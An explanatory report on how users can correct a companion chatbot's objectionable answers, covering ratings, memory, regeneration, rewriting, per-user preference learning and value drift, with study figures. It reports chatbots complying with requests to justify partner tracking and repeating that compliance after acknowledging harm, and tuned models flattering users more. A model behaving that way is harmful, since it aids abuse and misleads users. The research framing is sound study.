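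After the ratings, every account would open new chats and send the same set of prompts. People who don't know which accounts gave ratings would judge the answers by a rule written in advance. The researchers should test both groups on the same day, so that any new version of the model affects them equally. Because some companies say that feedback works slowly, the researchers should repeat the test after several more weeks of ratings.

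Half the accounts in each group would have memory on and half would have it off. With memory on, the product could remember the test chats, so that the tenth answer depends on the first nine. ChatGPT's temporary chats could prevent this. According to OpenAI, they can use existing memories without creating new ones, and the user can also start one with no personalisation. The researchers would want some ordinary chats as well, in case ratings have a personal effect that doesn't appear in temporary ones.

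Another group should object in words, for example by typing "don't talk about women that way", and give no rating. Memory is supposed to carry such an objection into later conversations. If the answers this group received didn't improve with memory on, the test might be too weak to detect a personal correction, and a lack of improvement among the raters would mean little.

| Result in new chats | Likely explanation |
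|---|---|
| Raters get fewer objectionable answers, but only with memory on | The product uses ratings in memory |
| Raters get fewer with memory on or off | The product keeps some other per-user state |
| Raters and non-raters improve equally over time | The provider changed the model or its settings for everyone |
| Only the accounts that objected in words improve | Memory picks up the typed objection, and ratings have no detectable effect |

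This test detects only correction for the individual user who gave the ratings. If the provider trains the shared weights on the ratings, accounts that never rated anything will benefit too, so comparing the groups will not show that benefit.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose 20% of answers are objectionable without ratings, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 10%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which is the test's power. A standard approximation for the number of independent answers needed in each group is

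n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200 answers per group.

The researchers would need many more answers if the effect is small or the remarks are rare. To detect a fall from 20% to 18%, they would need about 6,000 answers per group. If only 5% of answers were objectionable, they would need about 900 per group to detect a fall to 2.5%, so they should choose prompts that often provoke such remarks. Comparing the effect with memory on and off also takes more data. If ratings cut the rate from 20% to 10% with memory on and did nothing with it off, the researchers would need about 450 answers in each of the four groups to confirm that the two effects differ.

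All these figures assume that the answers are independent, meaning that one answer gives no information about the next beyond the group's overall rate. Answers from the same account usually aren't independent, because they draw on the same memory and the provider may have placed the account in a trial of a new model. If one answer is unusually polite, the others from that account may be too.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by a design effect,

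1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of answers from each account and r measures how similar they are. If r is 0, answers from one account are no more alike than answers from different accounts. If r is 1, every answer from an account gives the same result, and further answers add nothing. With ten answers per account and a modest r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The researchers would then need about 380 answers per group, from 38 accounts, instead of 200.

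A user who opens a second account to see whether her ratings have made a difference is comparing only one rated account with one unrated account. Even if she collects 200 answers from each, she can't separate the effect of rating from any other difference between them. The companion chatbot user who returned to a character from a new account had this problem, and the two accounts also had different conversation histories.

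If the study found no difference, ratings could still have a small effect. Suppose 20% of answers were objectionable in both groups, with 200 independent answers in each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points fewer among the raters to 8 points more. That would rule out the halving that a hopeful user might expect, but not a fall from 20% to 15%, which someone who talks to a companion for hours every week might well notice.

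## The view that per-user learning could make ratings work

Some researchers think the obstacle is how companies build their products. In their view, a thumbs-down does little for the person who clicks it because the product pools it with everyone else's or never connects it to her later conversations. A product that stored her ratings separately and could use them to change its answers could learn from her alone.

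Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that the usual training on human feedback assumes everyone has the same preferences, although one person may want a professional assistant and another a virtual friend. Training a separate model for each user would be impractical because it typically takes thousands of examples from that user. Researchers therefore look for something small that a system can fit to each user while it learns the rest from all users.

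### A preference vector for each user

The smallest kind of per-user state is a short list of numbers. In PReF, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues propose, a system scores each possible answer for a particular user with the formula

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here u is the user, x is her message and y is a possible answer to it. The features φ(x, y) are numbers that describe the answer, such as how formal or how long it is, and they are the same for every user. The preference vector w_u holds the user's own weight for each feature, which is positive if she likes the feature, negative if she dislikes it and zero if she doesn't care. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The total, r_u(x, y), predicts how much she will like the answer.

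Suppose there are two features, deference to tradition and respect for autonomy. A woman asks her companion whether to take a job in another city. One answer advises her to let her husband decide, with features (1, 0), and another encourages her to make up her own mind, with features (0, 1). The system knows nothing about her yet, so w = (0, 0), both answers score 0, and it gives her a 50% chance of preferring either. She prefers the second. A logistic update, a standard way to learn from such choices one at a time, changes the vector by

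step size × (1 − predicted chance of her choice) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer).

With a step size of 1, this is 1 × 0.5 × (−1, 1), so w becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The autonomy answer now scores 0.5 and the tradition answer −0.5. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that she will make the same choice next time. If she does, the vector changes less, because her choice was less surprising, and the prediction rises to 82%.

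Now suppose the product shows only the tradition answer and she gives it a thumbs-down. The system had put her chance of approving at 50%, and it adjusts only the weight of that answer's feature, so w becomes (−0.5, 0). The tradition answer now scores −0.5, while the autonomy answer and an evasive answer with neither feature both still score 0. The system has learned to avoid the tradition answer, but it has no basis for choosing between the other two.

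Nobody has to name the features in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange many users' choices between the same pairs of answers in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair. They then look for a small set of features that can reproduce the table if each user gets her own weights. They had GPT-4 label these features, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

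For a new user, the system has to estimate only the weights. It refits them to all her choices so far, with a penalty on large weights, because a single choice would otherwise push them up without limit. It also favours showing her pairs where it is least sure which answer she would prefer. With this selection, 15 choices were as useful as more than 40 from random pairs.

A product can use the vector by having the model write several answers and showing the one with the highest score. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the shortfall of any such method into two parts, both measured by value to the user. The first is the gap between the best possible answer and the best one the model wrote. The second is the gap between the best one the model wrote and the one the product showed. Learning from ratings can shrink only the second gap. If a companion's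 character description leads the model to write ten answers that all defer to tradition, the product can at best show the one that defers least.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the user's preferences earlier, while the model is still writing. A small neural network replaces the formula. At each step, the system adds the network's score for each likely next token to the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. It writes two answers this way, one based on its current estimate of the user's preferences and one that also tries wording whose score is uncertain. The user picks one, and the system retrains the network on all her choices so far, leaving the main model's weights unchanged.

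### Extra weights for each user

A preference vector can express only preferences that the shared features capture. Extra weights are more flexible because they alter the model's calculations. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a method that trains one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for a task such as tagging films, then adds a second adapter trained on a single person's records. The personal adapter raised accuracy on film tags by 12.7 percentage points over all queries, from 36.1% to 48.8%. Averaged over users, the gain was only 3.0 points, so people with many queries accounted for much of the larger gain. On two news tasks, the personal adapter gained less than one point.

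That training used people's records and no ratings. It shows that a few extra weights can capture one person's habits but may add little on some tasks.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did train on ratings, and stored even less for each person. Their system puts ten "soft tokens" before the user's message. These are lists of numbers that take the place of words but don't correspond to any. Each person's tokens are her own mixture of a shared set of components, so the system can apply what it learns from one user to others with similar preferences. Training adjusts her mixture and the shared weights to make the answers she preferred more likely and the ones she rejected less likely. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) similarly infers a compact description of a new user from only a few interactions.

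Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on what the user writes next and need no rating. After she replies, the system recalculates how likely each token of the model's answer would have been if the model had already seen her reply. The learning signal for each token is

log [P(token | conversation, her reply) / P(token | conversation)].

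A negative value means the token looks worse in hindsight, and training makes it less likely. If she had written "don't talk about women that way", the words of the insult should get negative values. When a user changes the subject, the values are close to zero. This method can't use a thumbs-down without a comment, because there is no reply for the model to read. The researchers updated an entire small model for one simulated user, so a product with millions of users would probably have to limit the update to an adapter.

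### Steering the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is answering. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, started by having GPT-4o write example answers of two opposite kinds, for instance for people who like luxury and people on a budget. They ran both sets through the model they wanted to steer and trained a simple classifier to tell the resulting activations apart. The classifier's coefficients give a direction, v, that leads from budget towards luxury. When the model answers a user, the system replaces its activations h with

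h + d × v,

where d is the strength of that user's preference. A positive d steers towards luxury and a negative d towards budget. If d is too large in either direction, the quality of the text suffers.

Bo and colleagues built three ways to set d. The user could move a slider, choose between pairs of answers before the conversation, or just chat and let the system learn from her messages. In the last case, the system changed d after each message by an amount proportional to

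dissatisfaction × direction.

One program estimated how unhappy the message sounded, and another estimated whether its meaning was closer to "I want more luxury" or "I want lower cost". A thumbs-down would show that the user was dissatisfied, but not which of the two they wanted, unless the system already had information on whether the disliked answer favored luxury or lower cost.

Fourteen people tried the three versions and an unsteered chatbot on tasks such as choosing a present or planning a trip to Paris. The steered chatbots came closer to the preferences participants had stated beforehand. An engineer could build a direction from tradition towards autonomy in the same way, but would need access to the model's activations, which companies don't give to users of closed models.

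### Preferences in words

A system can also turn feedback into sentences and add them to the context, as ChatGPT's memory does with preferences that users type. Hand-edited answers suit this approach because an edit, like the choice in the worked example, contains both a rejected and a preferred version, and the two usually differ in little besides what the user objected to. If a companion writes "let your husband decide" and the user changes it to "it's your decision", a language model can compare the two and record that she wants advice that leaves decisions to her. Bo and colleagues mention an earlier system, PRELUDE, that learns preferences from edits.

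Such notes can also draw on ratings. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize each person's ratings, conversations and self-description in a short profile, then gave that profile to the model that answered that person.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats with ChatGPT. Users retried a request with some feedback in about 27% of their messages, and repeated one without adding anything in only about 5%. When a user had given feedback, the researchers' model used it to rewrite the disappointing answer, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. The researchers also summarised each user's past conversations as a written profile and trained the model to take it into account.

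To test the result, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model inferred each user's preferences from their earlier chats and judged whether the trained model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones suited that user better. The trained model won 62.5% of these comparisons on personalisation when it had a profile of the user, up from 39.8% before training. A version trained on answers regenerated without the user's comment won 54.6%. So regenerated answers were more useful for training when the model had seen the user's comment.

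Ten recruited people also preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in more than 70% of comparisons. But neither they nor o3 were the users whose preferences the answers were meant to match.

### How many ratings one user must give

Several experiments report how much feedback their methods needed from one person.

| Study | Feedback from one user | Who gave it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
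| Shenfeld and colleagues | 15 choices between two answers | 28 volunteers | Preferred to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time |
| Qu and colleagues | About 20 choices for most of the gain, 40 to 60 for the peak | GPT-4o playing a user | Preferred to the untuned model's answer 94% of the time |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 50 written replies | A small model playing a user | Preferred to the untuned model's answer over 85% of the time |
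| Kirk and colleagues | About 46 ratings on average | Real people, 530 of whom took part in the test | Rated 5.8 points out of 100 above the untuned model |

A committed companion user could give this much feedback in an evening. Shenfeld and colleagues' study is the most encouraging for her because it used real people who each made few choices. Each volunteer saw 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 trained the system and the last 15 tested it. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The study also compared personalised answers only with GPT-4o's default answers. Showing each volunteer some answers tailored to somebody else would have been a stricter test of whether the choices mattered.

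Qu and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt, because some of the measured gain seems to come from something other than the user's choices. In one test they reversed some of the simulated user's choices before training on them. With no reversals, the answers scored 0.656 for how well they fitted her preference, against 0.451 for a network with no training. Reversing half the choices should have made the feedback almost worthless, but the score was still 0.610. Reversing 90% should have taught the system the opposite of what she wanted, but it scored 0.493. Averaged over the same comparisons, putting the preference in the prompt beat the untuned model about 89% of the time, against 94% for T-POP, although the prompt made little difference to the scores from a separate scoring model.

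Three of the four studies in the table relied on choices between answers or on written replies, which carry more information than a thumbs-down. The method of Ma, Jiang and colleagues is closer to an ordinary rating button, because the user sees one answer and scores it. The system predicts her score for a new answer by averaging her scores for the most similar past answers. It adds a bonus to the prediction when it has few similar answers to average, so that it keeps trying new kinds of answers.

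The number of ratings this takes depends heavily on d, the number of dimensions along which answers can differ. Ma, Jiang and colleagues prove limits on how fast any such method can learn in the worst case. Under their most favourable assumption, and with plenty of candidate answers to choose from, the average shortfall of the answer shown compared with the best candidate shrinks roughly in proportion to

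T^(−1/(d + 1)),

where T is the number of ratings. To halve the shortfall, the user has to give 2^(d + 1) times as many ratings. That is 8 times as many with two dimensions and 2,048 times as many with ten. The raw numbers that language models use to represent text can have thousands of dimensions, so learning from one person is hopeless unless a few of them account for most of the differences.

PReF needs far fewer ratings because it relies on a stronger assumption, that a feature counts the same in every conversation. One choice about a job therefore also affects the score of an answer about clothes. If the woman wants autonomy at work but likes tradition at weddings, the formula will get one of them wrong unless separate features distinguish them.

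Systems can also learn from other users' feedback. Ma, Jiang and colleagues group people who would rank answers in the same order and pool their ratings. This reduces the group's total shortfall, though some members may do worse than they would alone. In Puech's *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a tutoring system starts from earlier students' choices among six teaching styles and adjusts as a new student makes her own. Learning from others matters because most people provide little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests another method for adapting to new people, uses data averaging six conversations per person.

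### The test with 530 people

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with real users. It began in 2023 with PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the answers. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, side by side without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The second was trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had the same training plus soft tokens learned from the participant's own ratings. The fourth was an ordinary Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

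After the conversations, participants rated the personally tuned model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model, which was trained on everybody's ratings, 4.3 points above it. So about three quarters of the improvement came from training on everybody's ratings, and a person who had never rated anything could have had that part too. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the difference between the two tuned models was not significant when participants ranked the models.

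Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal part was so small because people who ask similar questions may also like similar answers. A model trained on pooled ratings could then already adapt somewhat to the person by adapting to her question. Changing tastes are a less likely reason, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave still held.

The model with a description in its prompt did worst, 3.6 points below the ordinary one. This doesn't show that written preferences fail in general, because the models were small, the researchers had not optimised the prompts, and much of the gap disappeared once they allowed for this version's shorter answers.

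Kirk and colleagues also checked how well simulated users stand in for real ones. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the transcripts of her four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as she would. It picked her favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the personally tuned one, the reverse of what people preferred. Tests with simulated users can therefore show that a method learns a given preference, but they are a poor guide to whether a real person would notice the difference.

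### Values or style

In most of these experiments, the system learned a style. Qu and colleagues' simulated users wanted answers that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. Kleine Buening and colleagues' first simulated user liked concise, casual answers for beginners. Shenfeld and colleagues tested real people, but used features learned from simulated users who differed over things such as length. Jin and colleagues drew their profiles from real conversations, and studied preferences about expertise, detail, tone and structure most closely. Bo and colleagues steered content, but by attributes such as a restaurant's price.

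PRISM-X comes closest to testing values. Participants had one conversation about something that represented their values and another about a topic on which people in their community disagree. The tuned models' advantage was no larger or smaller in these than in other conversations. Participants said how much they liked each model, how engaging and personalised it seemed, and what they would pay for it, but not whether its answers fitted their values. The researchers measured answers for length, flattery, friendliness, specificity and willingness to take a position, but not for which position they took. The tuned models wrote longer answers, flattered more and acted more like a friend, and participants favoured all three. A model could therefore score higher in a conversation about religion without moving closer to the participant's beliefs.

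The mathematics doesn't restrict these methods to style. PReF could learn deference to tradition as a feature if the people in the data disagreed about it and the pairs of answers differed in it. Otherwise, the formula would have no weight for that preference, and a new user's ratings couldn't teach it. Such gaps are more likely when researchers rely on simulated users, as they often do. Kirk and colleagues found that real participants raised subjects such as abortion and immigration, while simulated ones kept to safer debates such as remote work.

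Values also come up less often than style. Every answer has a length, so every rating can provide evidence about the length a user likes. If only one reply in 20 touches on how women should live, a user has to read 300 replies to see 15 that do. A product could shorten this by asking new users to choose between pairs of answers written to differ on such questions, much as Bo and colleagues did for prices. This would be a questionnaire about the user's values, which is probably a better source than waiting for her to rate a reply that offends her.

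The need to filter feedback creates another difficulty. Jin and colleagues had to filter their training data heavily, because feedback from real users was often of poor quality, harmful or out of line with common expectations. Without the filter, most of the gain disappeared. But a user with unusual values will also give feedback that is out of line with common expectations, so such a filter may remove the corrections she cares about.

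### What has reached consumers

Written preferences are already widely used. Kirk and colleagues describe custom instructions and memory as the dominant way to personalise deployed systems, and present learning from a person's own ratings as a separate line of research.

One published system that is deployed learns a much narrower preference. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes training a model to suggest opening messages that a particular user is likely to choose, and retraining it periodically as her preferences drift. The model learns from whether she picks a suggestion and how much she chats afterward. It affects how conversations start but does not change the chatbot's answers, and its measure of success is engagement.

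The computation required doesn't by itself explain why per-user learning from ratings is rare. Kirk and colleagues' ten soft tokens take up far less context than their written profiles, which averaged 581 tokens including the surrounding instructions. T-POP is slower than ordinary generation, but it can stop writing two answers once it has learned a user's preferences. Users also seem to want this kind of learning. PRISM-X participants found it more acceptable for a chatbot to learn from what they stated or rated (74 out of 100) than from what it inferred about them (53). A company would still have to decide which of a user's values its chatbot should adopt.

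If such a product appears, its users may find it hard to tell whether it works. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask chatbots for advice every day for five days. Some of the chatbots drew on earlier conversations or on a survey the person had filled in, and others were not personalised. Several changes in how people interacted with the chatbots over the week came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. A user who feels after a week of rating that her companion understands her better may have just got used to it.

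## Does regenerating an answer change the answers that follow?

Few chatbots learn from one person's ratings in these ways, so a user who dislikes an answer usually has to fix the problem within the current conversation. Regenerating the answer is the quickest way to try. It produces a different answer, but the same model still writes the next reply.

When the user presses the regenerate button, the product sends the model the same conversation again, up to her last message. The model's weights and context haven't changed, so it samples each new answer from the same probabilities.

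Regenerating an answer doesn't itself change the model, but it can change later answers in the same chat. If a user rejects three drafts and keeps the fourth, only the fourth stays in the conversation as context for the next reply. That is the only lasting effect within the chat, although the provider may also use the user's clicks in training.

Typing "try again" works differently because it adds a message to the conversation and leaves the rejected answer in the context. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) calls this "in-context regeneration" and distinguishes it from repeated draws from one prompt.

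### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose 20% of a companion's answers are objectionable, and each draft is independent of the others. The chance that three drafts in a row are all objectionable is

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Regenerating is therefore a very good way to replace one bad answer. But the chance of at least one objectionable answer in the next 20 turns is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99, or 99%,

which is what it would have been if she had never pressed the button.

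If the civil answer she kept halves the rate in later replies to 10%, the chance of another such remark in 20 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. She can expect two of them instead of four. For an even chance of seeing none, the rate would have to fall to about 3.4%.

These figures assume that every message carries the same risk and that the effect of the kept answer lasts for all 20 turns. The first assumption is probably wrong. For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) sent chatbots 1,600 requests for messages that justify digital abuse, such as tracking a partner. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 142 of them, or 8.9%. When the researchers resent those 142 in fresh sessions on the same day, it complied with 137. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 54 at first and with 52 of those the second time. Resending a request in a fresh session, like regenerating an answer,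 in effect draws again from the same probabilities, so regenerating would almost never have helped with these requests.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a similar pattern in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Rana measured how likely the model was to give the expected one-word answer to each of 2,500 prompts, and tried to collect equal numbers of prompts at every level of probability. There were too few in the middle, because for most prompts the model was either very likely or very unlikely to give that answer.

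An average of 20% can therefore hide large differences between messages. If a quarter of her messages get an objectionable answer 80% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 20%. But three drafts in a row will be objectionable for 0.25 × 0.8³ = 12.8% of messages, 16 times as many as if every message had the same 20% risk. When the first draft is objectionable, the second will be too 80% of the time. This may be what happened to the companion user who regenerated an answer several times and found every version discriminatory. In this position, changing the message or the character description is more likely to help than regenerating again.

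### Do earlier answers shape later ones?

The halving in this example was an assumption. Several experiments show that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, though the size of the effect varies widely.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit, such as a maths problem, a coding task or a database query. They kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks graded pass or fail, this turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. Earlier answers had misled the model in some conversations and helped it in others.

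They then replaced one earlier answer at a time and had the model write all the later ones again. Regenerating the later answers could change the result by itself, so they also reran 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, without replacing anything. Compared with these reruns, replacing an answer raised the score by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 219 replacements, 57 improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference. In the larger set of conversations, with five models, it hardly mattered how far back the replaced answer was.

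In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 answer 729 user messages from 150 real chatbot conversations. A second model judged that earlier answers had distorted 14.3% of the replies. Most often, the distorted reply followed an earlier answer even though the user had since corrected it or asked for something else. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found the problem in any of the 96 replies they retested. Some of those replies would probably have passed if regenerated with the earlier answers left in place, but it is unlikely that all 96 would have.

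Other researchers measured the effect by deleting the model's answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini completed 69% of the tasks with its own replies in the context and 90% without them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting earlier replies improved accuracy in all six, by 2 to 12 percentage points.

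The answer a user keeps can affect later ones. An insult left in the conversation can make another more likely, and regenerating the answer removes it. But these experiments scored tasks with right and wrong answers, so they don't measure how much one civil reply would reduce a companion's sexist remarks. Most single replacements in Li and colleagues' rerun changed nothing, so a user can't count on one replacement to halve those remarks.

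### What each correction leaves in the context

Regenerating, backtracking, rewriting and objecting in words all change what the model reads before its next reply, but they leave different things behind.

| Action | The offending answer | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | Removed | Another answer that the model was already likely to give |
| Backtrack | Removed, with everything after it | Nothing, until the user writes a new message |
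| Rewrite | Removed | An answer in the user's words, in the chatbot's turn |
| Object in words | Still there | Nothing, but an objection and usually an apology follow it |

Backtracking adds the least, which fits users' reports that its effect wears off.

Rewriting lets the user supply a better answer without waiting for the model to produce one. A language model continues a text, and earlier answers in that text serve as examples of how the character speaks. If the character has just said "it's your decision", a similar reply becomes more likely. A line written by the user has the same effect because it appears as the character's turn. Huang and colleagues filled GPT-5.2's earlier turns with unrelated text. One reply included the apology "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although the model had written none of them.

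An experiment with factual questions also suggests that giving the model a better answer works better than objecting to its answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 wrong answers that a small model had repeated when asked to answer again. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. When the user's message contained the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. When the model's answer was already correct, saying only "I think that's wrong" tended to make it waver without leading it to a better answer. Questions about values have no single right answer to supply, but a rewritten reply gives the model something specific to follow.

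Editing one answer may not be enough to change the ones that follow. *Deep Interaction* (2026), a paper on letting users edit a model's reasoning, reports that the model can repeat its earlier mistake because the edited text is so similar to the original. A companion chatbot's character description could also lead it to repeat a mistake if the user rewrites a reply but not the description.

Many chatbots don't offer this kind of editing. According to *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026), Gemini users can edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude users can edit any of their own messages, which starts a new branch of the conversation from that point. Barry and Hines built a chat program that rewrites the whole conversation, including the chatbot's answers, when the user describes a change. The 17 people who tried it found it easier to make corrections this way and were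 more confident that the chatbot would respect them. But 15 of them worked in technology, and the study recorded their impressions without testing whether later answers improved.

### Why an objection has to compete with the insult

After a user objects in words, the model reads both the insult and her objection before every later reply.

This is hard to avoid because a model builds its internal representation of each word from that word and the ones before it, so later messages can't change it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 points in conversations where a user had changed a detail. It could still recover the old version 87% to 90% of the time from the model's activations at the place where the user first mentioned the detail. The model therefore has to work out which version is current each time it answers.

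Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe how a chatbot's wrong assumption can still affect its answers after the user corrects it. In one example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the chatbot assumes a board meeting. She explains that the memo is about why a product launch failed. The chatbot adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a pitch to the board. In tests with two Gemini 2.5 models, the researchers found such traces of earlier assumptions in writing, planning and especially coding. In a small follow-up test, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. The traces disappeared, and the success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%.

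This suggests that a user who objects should also ask the companion to answer the original message afresh.

The wording of an objection may matter too. When Rana told the small model not to use a particular word, it still used the word in 5% of answers where the word had been unlikely to appear, and in 44% where it had been very likely. In about a quarter of the failures, the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, found something similar with formatting rules that a user sets and later withdraws. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, kept following withdrawn rules 13% of the time. The figure rose to 38% when a reminder at every turn listed the current rules and, under "do not follow", the withdrawn ones. It was 15% when the reminder listed only the current rules.

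These models were small, and avoiding a word is much simpler than respecting women. Still, "talk to me as an equal" is probably a safer instruction than one that repeats the insult to forbid it.

Objecting can also change the model's activations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an experiment on a long chat about chakras in which the model had come to reinforce misleading ideas, and its activations had shifted accordingly. The shift partly reversed when the researchers added one exchange in which the user asked for a review of the conversation and the model criticised its own answers.

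### How long a stated value holds

In the closest experiment to a user's struggle with a companion, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (*Model vs. User*, October 2026) tested what happens when a user favours one value and the chatbot's instructions favour another. They used three open models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B) and two pairs of values from Schwartz's list. The first pair was self-direction and security, which conflict, for example, in a conversation about leaving a stable job for a freer one. The second was universalism and power, which conflict when a manager can spend a budget on her own department or on the whole organisation. Another language model played the user, and each conversation lasted ten turns.

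To follow the values over time, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each value. They standardised the scores and subtracted one from the other:

A_t = score for value a at turn t − score for value b at turn t

Without any instructions, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. The researchers labelled these as value a in each pair, so a positive A_t means the reply leans the same way the model did without instructions.

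The researchers tried four ways of steering the chatbot. The first was a fixed system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, like a companion chatbot's character description. The second was an adaptive version that added reminders. A separate model graded each reply from −2 to 2. A grade of −1 triggered a request to bring the emphasis back towards the intended value, and −2 triggered a firmer one that began "Correct course now". Both requests told the chatbot to keep answering the user's request. The other two methods changed the model's activations directly.

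When only the user pushed for a value, the replies usually moved towards it. When the user and the chatbot's instructions favoured opposing values, the replies, averaged over the ten turns, reflected the value the model originally leaned towards in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether that value was the user's or the one in the instructions.

Early success often faded in later replies. When Qwen3-14B had a fixed prompt for self-direction and a user who pushed for security, it scored 2.10 on its first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 on later ones. Part of that drop was unrelated to the user, since Qwen's first replies scored high in every condition. Llama-3.1-70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while the smaller Llama stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

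The adaptive reminders helped in some conversations. When both the prompt and the user pushed the smaller Llama towards power, its replies stayed on the side of power for all ten turns with reminders, but swung back to universalism by the seventh turn with the fixed prompt. For self-direction and security, reminders worked no better than the fixed prompt. Changing the activations produced less backsliding, but some replies collapsed into repetition. In the worst case, Qwen's coherence score fell from about 84 out of 100 to 22.

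A woman who argues for her independence with a companion whose profile favours a settled, conventional life resembles the simulated users who pushed for self-direction against a prompt for security. If her companion's model also leans towards self-direction, she has a good chance of prevailing. A user who wants a more cautious or traditional companion would be pushing against that leaning, and might see each correction fade after a few replies. This comparison is loose, because the study did not test tradition as a value or involve real users. The researchers also did not check the probe's scores against human judgement.

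Instructions and preferences also lose influence as a conversation gets longer. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers instructed two models in the first turn to express more or less benevolence, then let the conversation run for 100 turns without repeating the instruction. Both the increase and the decrease gradually faded towards neutral. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, the model followed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% of those in force at the eighth. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that models followed users' preferences less well as the context grew from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. At a given context length, they did worse when more unrelated conversation separated the preference from the final question.

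The decline can stop before the benefit is gone. In the experiments in *Drift No More?* (2025), replies drifted away from what the user had asked for, but the drift levelled off, and reminders reduced it. A user may therefore keep most of the benefit by restating what she wants every so often, though she would have to keep doing so for as long as the conversation lasts.

The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drifted from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy or resembling therapy, and generally stayed stable when the user wanted help with code. Talking to a companion is much more like therapy than programming, so corrections may be harder to maintain in companion chats than tests on ordinary tasks suggest.

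### What reaches a new chat

Without memory, a new chat carries over nothing from earlier ones. When Lyu and colleagues objected to the abusive messages in the original conversations, ChatGPT and Claude acknowledged the harm every time. Yet the chatbots complied with nearly all the same requests in new sessions later that day. A week later, ChatGPT complied with 140 of the 142 requests and Claude with all 54. The researchers used the chatbots' programming interfaces and carried over no history, so the test shows what happens when a product stores nothing about the user.

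The warning worked better when it came before the request. All six chatbots in the study then refused nearly everything, including four that had otherwise refused almost nothing. This is a good reason to put an objection in custom instructions or a saved memory, where it comes before any request.

Regenerating an answer gives memory much less evidence of an objection than typing the objection does. The conversation now shows the user's original message followed by a civil answer, so if memory draws only on that version, it has no sign that the user objected. A rewritten answer has the same drawback unless the product also records the edit.

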